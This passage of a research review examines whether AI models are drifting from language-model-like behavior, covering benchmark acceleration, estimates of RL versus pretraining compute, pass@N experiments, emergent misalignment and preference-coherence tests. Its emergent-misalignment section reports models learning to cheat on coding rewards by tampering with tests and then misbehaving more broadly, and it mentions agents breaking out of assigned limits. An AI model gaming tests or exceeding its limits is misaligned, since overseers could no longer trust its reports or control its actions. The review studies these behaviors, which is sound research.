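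Outsiders cannot settle this disagreement, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still say that the public August report "overall understates" the acceleration, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. In the same post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised a company report on how fast Anthropic is progressing and where it stands against its scaling policy.

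### Objections to benchmark trends

Some critics object that an index has no natural unit. Nobody knows whether going from 130 to 140 is as large an improvement as going from 150 to 160, so progress that looks twice as fast may reflect the choice of scale. Item response theory supplies a unit of a kind, since each extra point multiplies a model's odds of solving a given question by a fixed factor, but this holds only if the formula is right. A different scale could turn a ratio of 1.85 into 1.5 or 2.5, or a sharp bend into a gentle curve.

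Comparisons of rank do not have this problem. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, released in December 2024, scored higher than GPT-4.5, a larger model without reasoning that came out two months later, and no rescaling that preserves the order of the models can reverse that. The objection is therefore a good reason to doubt any exact ratio, but only a weak reason to doubt that reasoning models pulled ahead.

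Another objection is that the slope depends on which benchmarks are chosen, and WeirdML shows that it can. Epoch's finding that three of its four metrics sped up partly answers this, but the three overlap heavily in subject matter. Todd found that METR's time horizons track Anthropic's index fairly well, which he thinks makes sense if both rely heavily on long coding tasks. In that case, the two partly measure the same thing. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR raised a similar worry about its own result, that the acceleration may apply only to tasks a program or a language model can grade, not to messier work. Until someone builds an equally long record for messy tasks, claims of acceleration should name the kind of task they cover.

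The most relevant objection to treating a speed-up as a sign of departure is that early gains from rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning (RL) can look like a lasting change. Suppose everything except RL adds 6 points a year and each tenfold increase in RL compute adds 8 more. While a developer increases RL compute tenfold a year, its models gain 14 points a year, the rate Epoch measured. When RL becomes so expensive that the developer can only double it each year, RL adds just 2.4 points and the total drops to 8.4. The chart would show a sharp speed-up followed by a slowdown, even though the relationship between compute and results never changed.

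The reasoning trend has lasted longer than a brief burst would. Epoch's line runs through 13 record-setting models from September 2024 to June 2026, and the last of them, Claude Fable 5, was within a point of it. The example above is still possible, because developers may have kept increasing RL compute for that long. To find out, researchers would need to know how fast RL compute has grown and what share of the budget it now takes, neither of which a benchmark chart shows.

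### Whether a faster trend points to a different kind of system

The two speed-ups in this record have different causes. The one in 2024 came with the extra RL used to train reasoning models. The one at Anthropic since late 2025 seems to come largely from faster research, much of it done with AI help, and nothing in METR's account suggests that the company has stopped building language models. Yet both appear on a chart as a steepening line, as did the fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026.

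A faster trend is therefore weak evidence of a departure from language-model-like behavior, though it is strong evidence that researchers would have less time to react to one. That is a good reason to watch the trend and decide in advance how to respond to a given speed-up.

Differences between benchmarks may be more informative than the overall slope. If models learn most of their new skills from RL, their scores should rise fastest on tasks that resemble the training and slowly elsewhere. Better text prediction should raise scores more evenly, including on unusual tests that nobody trains for. Progress on WeirdML has not sped up, which fits the first pattern. If that pattern is real, training on human text accounts for less of these models' skills than it used to. One benchmark with a single year of earlier data is weak evidence, but researchers could test the idea by tracking tasks that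 developers have little reason to train on.

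## Estimates of how training compute is divided between pretraining and reinforcement learning

The compute mix is the division of a model's training compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning (RL). Benchmark charts don't show this division, but it bears on the second property of language models, training mostly on human text. Pretraining pulls a model toward human ways of writing and, to some extent, of reasoning. RL usually checks only the result, so a solution that no person would think of can earn the same reward as one from a textbook.

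This suggests the hypothesis that the more a model's training comes from reward instead of human text, the less its behavior needs to resemble that text. But a model might keep its human habits even after a lot of RL because they help it earn reward. Nobody has shown that models stop behaving like language models at a particular mix, so the compute mix is at best an early and indirect indicator of that change.

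### How analysts estimate the two parts

Pretraining compute is fairly easy to estimate if the developer publishes the model's size and the amount of training data:

pretraining compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For each token, the model does about 2 operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more. The formula counts only active parameters because many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses a small part of the network for each token.

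RL is harder to estimate this way. The model writes rollouts, reads the output of its tools and then trains on the results, and developers rarely publish how many tokens each of these steps involved. Analysts therefore usually start from the hardware:

RL compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilization × time

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed used for the model's arithmetic. It tends to be lower in RL than in pretraining because most of the chips are generating text. A model generates one token at a time, and the chips spend much of the generation time waiting for data from memory.

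*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an analysis for Epoch AI, assumes a utilization of 0.15 to 0.35 for pretraining and 0.05 to 0.20 for RL, but its appendix gives a lower range for RL, 0.01 to 0.10. The difference matters because the estimate of RL compute is proportional to the assumed utilization.

### A worked case: Reflection's Beam

Beam is the AI company Reflection's first open-weight model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives most of the figures needed for both formulas. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active for each token, and Reflection pretrained it on 23.8 trillion tokens. The first formula gives 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

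Calculating from the hardware figures gives a similar result. Reflection used 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for 21.9 days, and it puts each chip's peak speed at 2,250 trillion operations per second. Running constantly at that speed, the chips would have done 2.6 × 10^25 operations. Average utilization was 18% while the run was active, and 77% of the total time went into steps that Reflection kept. Multiplying the three numbers gives 3.6 × 10^24 operations, within 10% of the first estimate.

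For RL, Reflection used about 10,500 of the same chips for about four weeks. At peak speed they would have done 5.7 × 10^25 operations. Reflection's table of utilization figures covers pretraining and midtraining but not RL, so the result depends on an assumption:

| Assumed RL utilization | RL compute (operations) | RL compute ÷ pretraining compute | RL share of the two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
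| 1% | 0.6 × 10^24 | 0.17 | 15% |
| 5% | 2.9 × 10^24 | 0.86 | 46% |
| 10% | 5.7 × 10^24 | 1.7 | 63% |
| 20% | 11.4 × 10^24 | 3.4 | 77% |

RL accounted for either a small share of Beam's training compute or most of it, depending on the assumed RL utilization. Pretraining and RL used equal compute if utilization was about 6%.

The highest estimate, that RL used 2.2 times as much compute as pretraining, is implausible. Including interruptions, Beam's pretraining averaged only about 13% of peak speed over the 21.9 days. RL would have had to match that for the estimate to hold, and it probably did worse. In Reflection's midtraining, utilization fell on longer inputs, from 13.7% on sequences of 32,000 tokens to 7.7% on sequences of 512,000.

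Counting tokens suggests a figure in the lower half of the table. Reflection's RL jobs processed more than 80 million rollouts. (The report's figure of 100 million also includes preliminary tests and a later distillation stage.) If the model generated each token once, at 2 operations per active parameter, and trained on it once, at 6, the average rollout would have needed about 220,000 tokens for RL to use as much compute as pretraining. The median rollout took about 12 minutes. In Reflection's tests on recorded coding sessions, the full-precision model wrote 36 to 135 tokens per second for each user, so it would have written 26,000 to 97,000 tokens in 12 minutes without a pause.

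This check leaves out two large sources of computation. A few rollouts lasted for hours, so the average was longer than the median. The model also had to reread its earlier context after each update to its weights, and for much of the run it processed more fresh input than output. Including both could double or triple the total. RL probably used about as much computation as pretraining or somewhat less, although it took more than twice as much chip time.

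The RL share also depends on whether an estimate counts rollout generation. At its peak, the RL system had 1,920 chips calculating changes to the model's weights and 8,576 generating rollouts. If the first group ran at the 7.7% utilization of long-context midtraining for all four weeks, it did about a quarter as much computation as pretraining. Both definitions are reasonable, but counting only this computation gives a much lower RL share than the usual estimates, which include generation.

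### What other developers have disclosed

Most developers publish too little for a calculation like this one. When OpenAI launched o3 in April 2025, it said the model had used about ten times as much training compute as o1. The comparison probably refers to RL, since a tenfold rise in total compute would have needed a far larger base model or an RL stage many times the size of pretraining. OpenAI didn't say how much RL compute o1 had used, so RL's share of o3's training compute can't be calculated from this figure.

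When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it presented a chart that put the model's RL compute at ten times that of its predecessor, Grok 3, and about equal to Grok 4's pretraining compute. xAI did not explain how it measured either. If it measured chip time, as a company planning its hardware might, RL could have used far fewer operations than pretraining.

In February 2026, Cursor, which makes a coding editor, announced that post-training its coding model Composer 1.5 had taken more compute than pretraining. It said it had scaled RL 20 times further on the same pretrained model it used for the first Composer. If nearly all the post-training was RL, the first Composer's RL compute was at least about 5% of its pretraining compute. Post-training can more easily exceed pretraining when the base model is small, so Cursor's high ratio doesn't mean it did more RL than OpenAI or xAI.

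RL can take a much smaller share of compute in open projects. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) adds up the compute of a whole language-model pipeline and finds that RL took about 1.4 million GPU-hours, or 17% of the total excluding offline data generation. In the same unit, RL took about 69% of the combined chip time of Beam's pretraining and RL. The total behind the 17% figure also includes other stages of the pipeline, but that cannot explain most of the gap.

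| Model | Date | RL compared with pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | January 2025 | 3.75% as much | Published estimate |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About equal | Company's chart, method unknown |
| Composer 1.5 | February 2026 | More than pretraining | Company's statement, covers all post-training |
| Beam | November 2026 | 0.17 to 3.4 times as much, probably no more than about 1 | Calculated from hardware and token counts |

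### Final training runs are a small part of research compute

Each of these figures describes the training of one finished model. Developers also use compute for experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. Denain and Wu compared the estimated cost of final training runs with total spending on research compute at three companies. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of the total at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, the last two both Chinese developers. For OpenAI, that was about $500 million out of $5 billion.

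The three estimates have wide margins of error. For example, Denain and Wu could only place the cost of one of MiniMax's video models between $5 million and $51 million, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models. But only a very large error would make final runs the majority of spending.

A company could use most of its research compute on RL while most of the training compute for its released models still goes to pretraining, or the reverse. News that a developer has moved most of its chips to RL is therefore much better evidence of what it expects to matter next than of why its current model behaves as it does. Spending is also an imperfect measure of computation, since experiments usually use chips less efficiently than final runs do.

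### From the shift toward RL to the return of pretraining

RL's share of training compute rose quickly in 2025, from a few percent in R1-Zero to about half in Grok 4. The models come from different companies with different methods, so they don't form a single trend, but every public comparison from that year shows RL's share rising.

Part of the rise in reinforcement learning's share came from developers limiting pretraining. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that GPT-5 used less training compute than the larger GPT-4.5. Epoch's explanation was that OpenAI was getting better returns from more post-training on a smaller model than from another very large pretraining run, but hadn't had time to scale post-training to a comparable size. Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

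How soon RL compute catches up with pretraining compute depends on how fast pretraining grows. RL compute that starts at 4% of pretraining compute and grows tenfold a year would catch up in about 1.4 years if pretraining stays the same size, or about 3.5 years if pretraining grows fourfold a year. OpenAI's total computing power grew roughly fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

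In 2026, the steep fall in OpenAI's loss curve made gains from pretraining visible again. If much of the compute that OpenAI credits for the fall went into pretraining, RL's share of the company's training compute may have stopped rising or even shrunk. Nobody outside the company knows the split, and Epoch notes that it has little data on the training compute of closed frontier models after early 2025.

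### Whether a rising RL share is a one-way sign

RL's share of training compute can fall while the amount of RL grows. For example, a developer might spend one unit of compute on pretraining and one on RL for one model, then ten units on pretraining and three on RL for the next. RL's share would drop from 50% to 23%, but the new model would get three times as much RL. If the hypothesized effect of reward on behavior depends on the total amount of RL, the falling share would be falsely reassuring.

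The best split also depends on the size of the model. In the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, the best share of compute to spend on RL for a model with 20 million parameters rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. A model with little pretraining gained more from further pretraining than from RL, and RL became more useful once the model had a good start. For larger models, additional RL hardly changed the share of puzzles solved at least once in 16 attempts, and sometimes slightly reduced it. Spending the same compute on pretraining could improve that measure more. These models are tiny by commercial standards, but the results give developers a reason to return to pretraining after a period of expanding RL, as OpenAI seems to have done.

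A new training method could make the split between pretraining and RL compute hard to define. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) compares the usual separate stages with a unified method that mixes midtraining data into the RL updates. The unified method was more accurate at small and large budgets in all three evaluations, while separate stages were competitive at medium budgets on problems like those in training. In a unified run, a single weight update can reflect both text prediction and reward. Developers would have to decide which part of the compute to count as RL, so two developers using identical methods could report different shares.

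Midtraining also blurs the boundary between pretraining and RL, even in ordinary staged training. Beam's midtraining took about 94 hours and included problems, solutions and tutorials written by other models. This is text prediction, so a two-way split would count it as pretraining, but much of the text didn't come directly from people. A developer could keep RL small and still move away from human text by training on machine-written text instead.

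The share of compute used for RL can therefore rise or fall for ordinary reasons of cost and efficiency. A jump from 10% to 60% would justify a closer look at the model's behavior, but by itself it would be weak evidence of a departure from language-model-like behavior, just as a fall back to 20% would be weak evidence that the danger had passed.

### Compute share and influence on behavior

A small amount of RL can change a model a great deal. GPT-3 continued text, and OpenAI trained it further to follow instructions, producing InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. The fine-tuning and RL together used less than 2% as much compute as GPT-3's pretraining. The compute split alone would have given little sign of a change that users would have noticed immediately.

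A large amount of RL may mostly make existing skills more reliable. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in 20% of its attempts. Over 16 independent attempts, it has about a 97% chance of solving the problem at least once. If RL raises its success rate to 80%, users will see a much better model, but the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts rises only to nearly 100%. The flat 16-attempt results for larger models in Shen and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this explanation. Meta's Muse Spark fits it less well, because its 16-attempt score on training problems kept rising during RL.

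Beam could fit either account. Its base model solved 49.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real software problems, and the final model solved 81.1%, though the test settings differed. At the start of RL, the model could reliably solve about 10% of the competitive programming problems it trained on, and by the end about 70%. Reflection did not report how often the early model solved the remaining problems by luck, so we can't tell how many of the later successes came from new skills.

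Rewards contain little information, which is another reason to doubt that equal compute means equal influence. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit, so even if all 80 million of Beam's rollouts received one, the verdicts would fit in a 10-megabyte file, while its pretraining data contained 13.7 trillion different tokens. RL is therefore unlikely to have given Beam much new knowledge about the world. However, as AlphaZero showed, a system that practices enough can turn a small amount of information into a lot of skill, and what it learns that way need not look human.

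RL can also influence a model that was not trained with it directly. Reflection used the four-week RL run to produce one expert model and trained another for safety and conversation. It then trained a copy of the midtrained model to imitate both, and released that copy as Beam. The released model's behavior reflects the first expert's RL, even though reward never directly adjusted its own weights.

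Developers can also imitate each other's models, which complicates comparisons between companies. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's claim that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its models. Anything MiniMax's models learned from Claude's RL would not appear in estimates of MiniMax's own RL compute.

Researchers could learn more by repeating the chess experiments at larger scales. If pretraining loss stopped predicting performance after RL, because models with poor pretraining caught up through RL alone, that would be better evidence of human text losing its influence than any change in how compute is divided. Outsiders would need several versions of the same model to run that test, and frontier developers normally release only one.

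## Experiments on how trained behavior generalizes

The compute mix measures how much reinforcement learning (RL) a model received, but not what the RL changed. To find that out, researchers train a model on a narrow task and look at how its behavior changes on other tasks. In a language-model-like system, such training mostly selects among things the base model could already do. Skills or dispositions that the base model lacked, and that have no source in human text, would be evidence of a departure. The second condition matters because a skill that is new to a model may still be described in textbooks.

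### Pass@N and the dispute over new skills

A model that fails a problem once may still be able to solve it, so researchers let it try many times. Pass@N is the share of problems a model solves at least once in *N* attempts. If attempts at a problem are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Pass@N is the average of this chance over all the problems in a test.

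Pass@1 and Pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Here is a made-up test with two problems:

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 96% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Users would see a much better model, although it has lost its only way of solving problem B.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that RL-trained models did better than their base models with one attempt at a problem, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. This happened in mathematics, coding and problems with images. In one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

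Lucky guesses could explain such a result, so the researchers read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it solved. In one set, 24 of 25 problems had at least one solution with valid reasoning. On only two problems, they also measured how predictable the RL model's solutions were to the base model, and found that the base model could easily have written them. By contrast, a model trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts both had.

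*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang et al., 2026) explains why ordinary RL gets stuck on the hardest problems. When every attempt fails, none scores above the group's average, so the model learns nothing. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, ordinary RL lowered Pass@256 by 0.5 points on average. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on a teacher model's solutions to a few problems near the limit of their ability before applying RL. After three rounds, Pass@256 was 9.8 points above that of the base models. The new ideas probably came from the teacher, with RL making them reliable.

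Liu and colleagues (2025) reported that prolonged RL widened the range of problems a model could solve. This contradicts Yue and colleagues less directly than it seems to, because they had left open whether a model trained for much longer could overtake the base model.

Cheng and colleagues, whose scaling forecasts came up earlier, found both patterns in the model they had trained on mathematics, which belongs to the Qwen family:

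| Test | Pass@1 before and after RL | Pass@1024 before and after RL |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 15.7% → 33.5% | 90.0% → 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% → 24.0% | 76.7% → 83.3% |
| BoxNet (planning how to move boxes) | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34.0% → 51.0% |

The two AIME results are weak evidence in either direction. Each test has 30 questions, and the changes in Pass@1024 came from four questions across both tests. On three of them, the better model was right only one to three times in 1,024 attempts, while random guessing would be right about once, since AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The gain on BoxNet is larger, but it doesn't prove that the model learned something new. If RL raises the success rate on a problem from 0.05% to 1%, the chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts rises from 40% to nearly 100%. Cheng and colleagues proved, in a simplified mathematical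 model, that RL can widen or narrow coverage just by changing how often a model uses strategies it already has.

### New routes to an answer

Cheng and colleagues compared how the base model and the RL-trained model solved problems. They collected 16 answers from each model to each of 240 questions from six tests, then used another language model to group the answers by solution method. The RL-trained model used fewer methods per question, 2.66 on average against the base model's 3.24. However, 12.7% of its answers used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question.

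The 12.7% figure may not be evidence of new reasoning, because 16 samples can easily miss a route the base model sometimes takes. If the base model takes a route 5% of the time, 16 samples will miss it 44% of the time, and at 1% they will miss it 85% of the time. The base model could plausibly use a route up to about 17% of the time without it appearing in 16 samples. A second batch of 16 base answers would also contain routes missing from the first, and researchers would need to know how many to interpret the 12.7%.

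More samples lower the upper limit on the true success rate but can't bring it to zero. After 1,024 failures, the rate could still be as high as 0.29%. The most striking case in the study is a box-moving problem that Google's Gemma model never solved in 1,024 attempts before RL and solved 749 times afterwards. The base model may have had a tiny chance of success that RL increased several hundredfold, or RL may have given it an ability it lacked. No practical number of samples can rule out the first explanation.

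A method can also be new to the model without being new to people. In one coding example, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the RL model's 16 answers used binary search, which repeatedly halves a sorted list to find a value. Introductory programming courses teach binary search. To show a departure from language-model-like behavior, experts would also have to examine the methods missing from the base model's answers and fail to recognize them.

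### Building skills out of known parts

RL could also produce new skills by combining old ones. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) tested this with invented biographies, so the answers could not be in the pretraining data. The task combined recalling facts stored in the model's weights with using facts given in the prompt. Models that learned the combined task from examples scored 90% on familiar facts and 18% on new ones. RL closed this gap, but only if the model had first mastered each skill separately.

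*Select and Improve* (2026) found a stricter limit on generalization. After a model had seen worked examples of two-part problems, RL taught it to solve problems with three to five parts. Without those examples, RL did not help, even though the model could do each part alone.

Qu's *Primitives and Paths* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. In experiments on three small models, RL failed to improve models that could reliably do every part of a task but never produced a complete solution during training. After the models were given a modest number of examples that combined the parts, they could produce complete solutions, and RL then improved them substantially. Whether RL builds a new skill therefore depends partly on whether the model happens to succeed at least once during training.

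In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The models then solved versions with more numbers and with arrangements of steps that were absent from training. This was real generalization, of a kind that pass@N can miss, although every step was still ordinary arithmetic.

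Combining known skills is the most plausible way for RL to lead a language model beyond human text, since the model could use each new combination to build the next. The published experiments show only a few steps of this process and mostly use small models. Frontier developers use far more RL, so their models could have gone much further.

### Side effects of training on mathematics

RL also changes behavior on tasks unrelated to the training. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma on the same mathematics problems, and the two models' scores on many other tests moved in opposite directions. On a test of using software tools, Qwen fell from 30.9% to 22.7% while Gemma rose from 43.3% to 52.6%. The difference suggests that these side effects depended heavily on what each model had learned beforehand, not on reward alone.

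In one test, the original Qwen model made one correct request to a tool that looks up facts about axolotls. The RL-trained model made the same request, but then asked for the tool's output, made up the rest of the conversation and repeated the request. The test marked it wrong. Base models commonly continue a conversation by inventing the other side, so this strange side effect fits language-model behavior well.

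### Emergent misalignment from cheating

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehavior that results from narrow training, as in Betley and colleagues' experiment with insecure code. That model learned from examples that someone else had written. To learn whether reinforcement learning (RL) has the same effect, researchers need to study models that discover bad behavior through their own attempts. The natural case is reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the task as intended, for example by tampering with the tests that check its code.

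Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learned to cheat in its real coding environments also became misaligned in other situations. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently replicated the effect in an open-source environment, with four or five training runs per condition. Making the environment harder to cheat reduced misalignment on unrelated tests, and so did inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable.

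As with insecure code written on request, this suggests that the model learns from what the behavior implies about character. A simpler possible explanation is that the model learned to misbehave only when given the special prompt, which the later tests leave out.

*Shallow Beliefs* also tried to protect models by training them on synthetic documents instead of changing the prompt. Behavioral tests suggested that the models had adopted the intended belief, but cheating still made them more misaligned. This result counts against the idea that misalignment spreads through what a model believes about its own character, unless the documents produced only a superficial belief.

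*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) looked for early signs of cheating in coding RL with exploitable rewards. Models began to judge whether their code was correct, recognize that the tests measured this imperfectly, and reason about exploiting the difference. These signs appeared before sustained cheating, predicted how severe it would be, and rose and fell with misalignment outside coding. The link to misalignment is a correlation across saved versions of the models, so a common cause could explain it.

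### The persona account

Marks and colleagues explain emergent misalignment with what they call the persona selection model, in which the Assistant is the persona that answers users. The model predicts that training on an example will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that input. The account also covers training without demonstrations. After training on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German, one model answered in German when told to be Pangolin.

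Evidence from inside models supports this. Wang and colleagues, whom Marks and colleagues cite, found a feature inside GPT-4o that strongly controls emergent misalignment and is active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Strengthening single features made aligned models misbehave in up to 62% of answers, and adjusting features returned misaligned models to nearly normal behavior. The researchers searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found stories about villains and domination.

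Misalignment also varies with what a model was like beforehand. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity on test questions before narrow training predicted how aligned its answers would be afterwards. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, post-training could determine which persona the assistant took on but could not instill values that the model had not learned in pretraining.

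Behavior that earns no reward is further evidence that models still draw on human writing. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its decisions seemed to get worse when it did. Training for useful answers seems unlikely to produce either behavior, but people often describe their clothes and express panic in writing.

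Vetter and colleagues could not reliably cause emergent misalignment by training models on the villain stories themselves, but training on synthetic questions and answers based on those stories did cause it. The persona account can explain this, since a story about a villain gives little evidence about the Assistant. Still, the link from human text to misbehavior appears less direct than the retrieved stories suggest.

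*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that an earlier account based on character relied on correlations without testing them through interventions. It also describes a rival explanation that needs no persona, in which training on one feature may spill over to others that lie close to it inside the network because the features often occurred together in pretraining text. Which explanation is right matters a great deal for preventing misalignment, but less for detecting a departure from language-model-like behavior, since both trace the generalization to human text.

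Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. They ask whether an AI assistant could have goals or preferences that don't belong to any character it plays. The underlying network might have its own goals and play the Assistant only to achieve them, or it might work like a neutral simulator that contains the Assistant and has no goals itself. They think the answer may depend on a model's size and training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* leaves open whether the tie between a model and its persona survives large amounts of RL. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) adds that the account doesn't predict how coherent a newly selected character will be.

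The account is also hard to refute. Marks and colleagues attribute strange mistakes to the model's limited abilities and self-contradictions to conflicting beliefs about the Assistant. When nonsense strings make models comply with harmful requests, they attribute this to something like a software bug. Each explanation is plausible, but with enough of them almost any behavior could fit. Marks and colleagues name one kind of counterevidence, text that serves a purpose other than portraying the character, such as digits that carry a hidden message. To test the account fairly, researchers would have to write down, before training the model, what they expect the character to do.

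### Results that would count as a departure

| Result | Why text patterns would not explain it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| An RL-trained model regularly uses methods that thousands of base samples miss and that experts don't recognize | The method would have no visible source in the base model or in human writing | The new routes that Cheng and colleagues describe include standard ones such as binary search |
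| RL builds long chains of new skills without worked examples | The model would be learning mainly from its own successes | RL can combine known skills, but often only after examples |
| A model that learned to cheat exploits every automatic scorer but is otherwise as honest and kind as before | The behavior would spread according to how rewards work, while human associations link cheating to bad character | Cheating has spread to broader misalignment, as human associations would suggest |
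| Inoculation prompting stops working as RL increases | The implied character would no longer affect what the model learns | It still works in *Shallow Beliefs* |
| Changing persona features no longer changes the model's behavior | Something other than those features would be in control | The features still control misalignment in the four models that Vetter and colleagues studied |

The third row needs careful interpretation because some people cheat on tests but behave well otherwise. The result would be convincing only if it held across many tasks and researchers had predicted beforehand that a human-like character would behave differently.

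None of these results would prove that a system is dangerous. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, argued in a December 2025 talk that alien motivations imply strange behavior on some unfamiliar inputs, but that a catastrophe also requires the strangeness to appear on the inputs that matter and to take the form of seeking power. He also criticized people who count every strange behavior as evidence of alien motivations and ignore the many cases in which models generalize well.

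An effect that grows with the amount of RL would be the strongest evidence of a departure. A single strange result could come from a faulty reward, a small test or the choice of base model. Researchers could save copies of one model throughout a long RL run and give each copy the same tests. Cheng and colleagues compared routes only at step 200 of a run that continued to step 350. They could repeat the comparison at several steps, with 1,024 base answers per question and a second batch of base answers as a control. If the share of unfamiliar routes kept rising well above the control, and specialists could not find those routes in human work, selection from the base model would become a poor explanation.

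## Tests and incident reports on whether AI systems pursue stable goals

The generalization experiments show that training on one task can change a model's behavior on others. Whether the model pursues the same goals across tasks is a separate question, related to the last of the five properties, goals that shift with context. A strongly coherent system would have lost this property because it would have the same goals in every situation. Researchers have looked for coherence in models' answers to questions about preferences and in the pattern of their mistakes. In 2026, incidents in which AI agents broke out of their assigned limits added a different kind of evidence.

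### Coherence, competence and persistence

To measure how consistently an AI system pursues a goal, a researcher could put it in many unrelated situations, with different users, roles and tasks, and infer a goal from its choices in some of them. The researcher would then check how well that goal predicts the system's choices in the rest. The useful situations are those where the inferred goal and the assigned task call for different actions, because where they agree, a system with no goals of its own would act the same way.

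Competence is the ability to achieve a goal, whatever the goal is. A model that solves hard problems for anyone who asks is competent, but it may have no goal that carries over from one user to the next. Persistence means continuing with one task despite obstacles. An agent that spends three days trying to pass a test is persistent, but this isn't evidence of coherence if it drops the test as soon as someone gives it other work. METR's time horizons depend on competence and persistence, so they can grow without any change in coherence.

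### Whether a model's choices fit one ranking

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred, allowing only the answers A and B. They repeated the questions with the options in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

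If the choices are coherent, one can give every outcome a number, called its utility, so that the model tends to choose the outcome with the higher number. The researchers allowed for noise by giving each utility a mean μ and a spread σ:

probability of choosing *x* over *y* = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the gap between the two means into a probability. If *x* has a mean of 1, the other option has a mean of 0, and both have a spread of 1, the model should choose *x* 76% of the time. The better these predictions match the model's choices, the more coherent its preferences are.

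The fit improved as models got larger. Cycles, in which a model chooses *x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*, became rare. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in 25% of triples, because two of the eight possible answer patterns are cycles, while the largest models did so in less than 1%. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible results, as a rational agent would, and were more averse to futures in which their own preferences had changed.

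*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) replicated the basic result with seven newer models and four subjects, including countries and animals. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, and at least 88.9% for every model and subject. The researchers then used the rankings in behavioral experiments and, as the title indicates, found that preferences did not carry over into behavior. Mazeika and colleagues had reported a partial link. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-ranked option a little over 60% of the time.

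Some critics think that the forced choice creates preferences that the models don't have. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that they had no preference or that it depended on the circumstances. When asked directly about their preferences, models gave such answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. Pure indifference can't explain the replication, because a model that chose at random would not give predictable answers. Many models probably lean consistently one way when forced to choose, without holding the preference strongly. "It depends" is also roughly the answer one would expect from a system whose goals shift with context.

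A single ranking may be the wrong way to describe a model's preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) varied the wording of its questions and whether it told the model to answer in a role, such as a professional comedian, and concluded that several orderings predict a model's preferences better than one. If the different orderings turn out to belong to different roles, the result would support the view that models have many characters, each with its own preferences.

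All these tests ask models what they prefer, and people's stated preferences often differ from their behavior. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) criticizes an earlier attempt to study models' actual choices for using only hypothetical cases. It also cites Yamin and colleagues, who examined choices directly and found only moderate coherence.

A perfectly consistent preference ranking would not show a departure from language-model-like behavior if the ranking came from human text and changed with the role the model was playing. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities become more alike as the models get larger, and they suspect overlapping pretraining data is the cause.

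### Whether a model's errors go in the same direction

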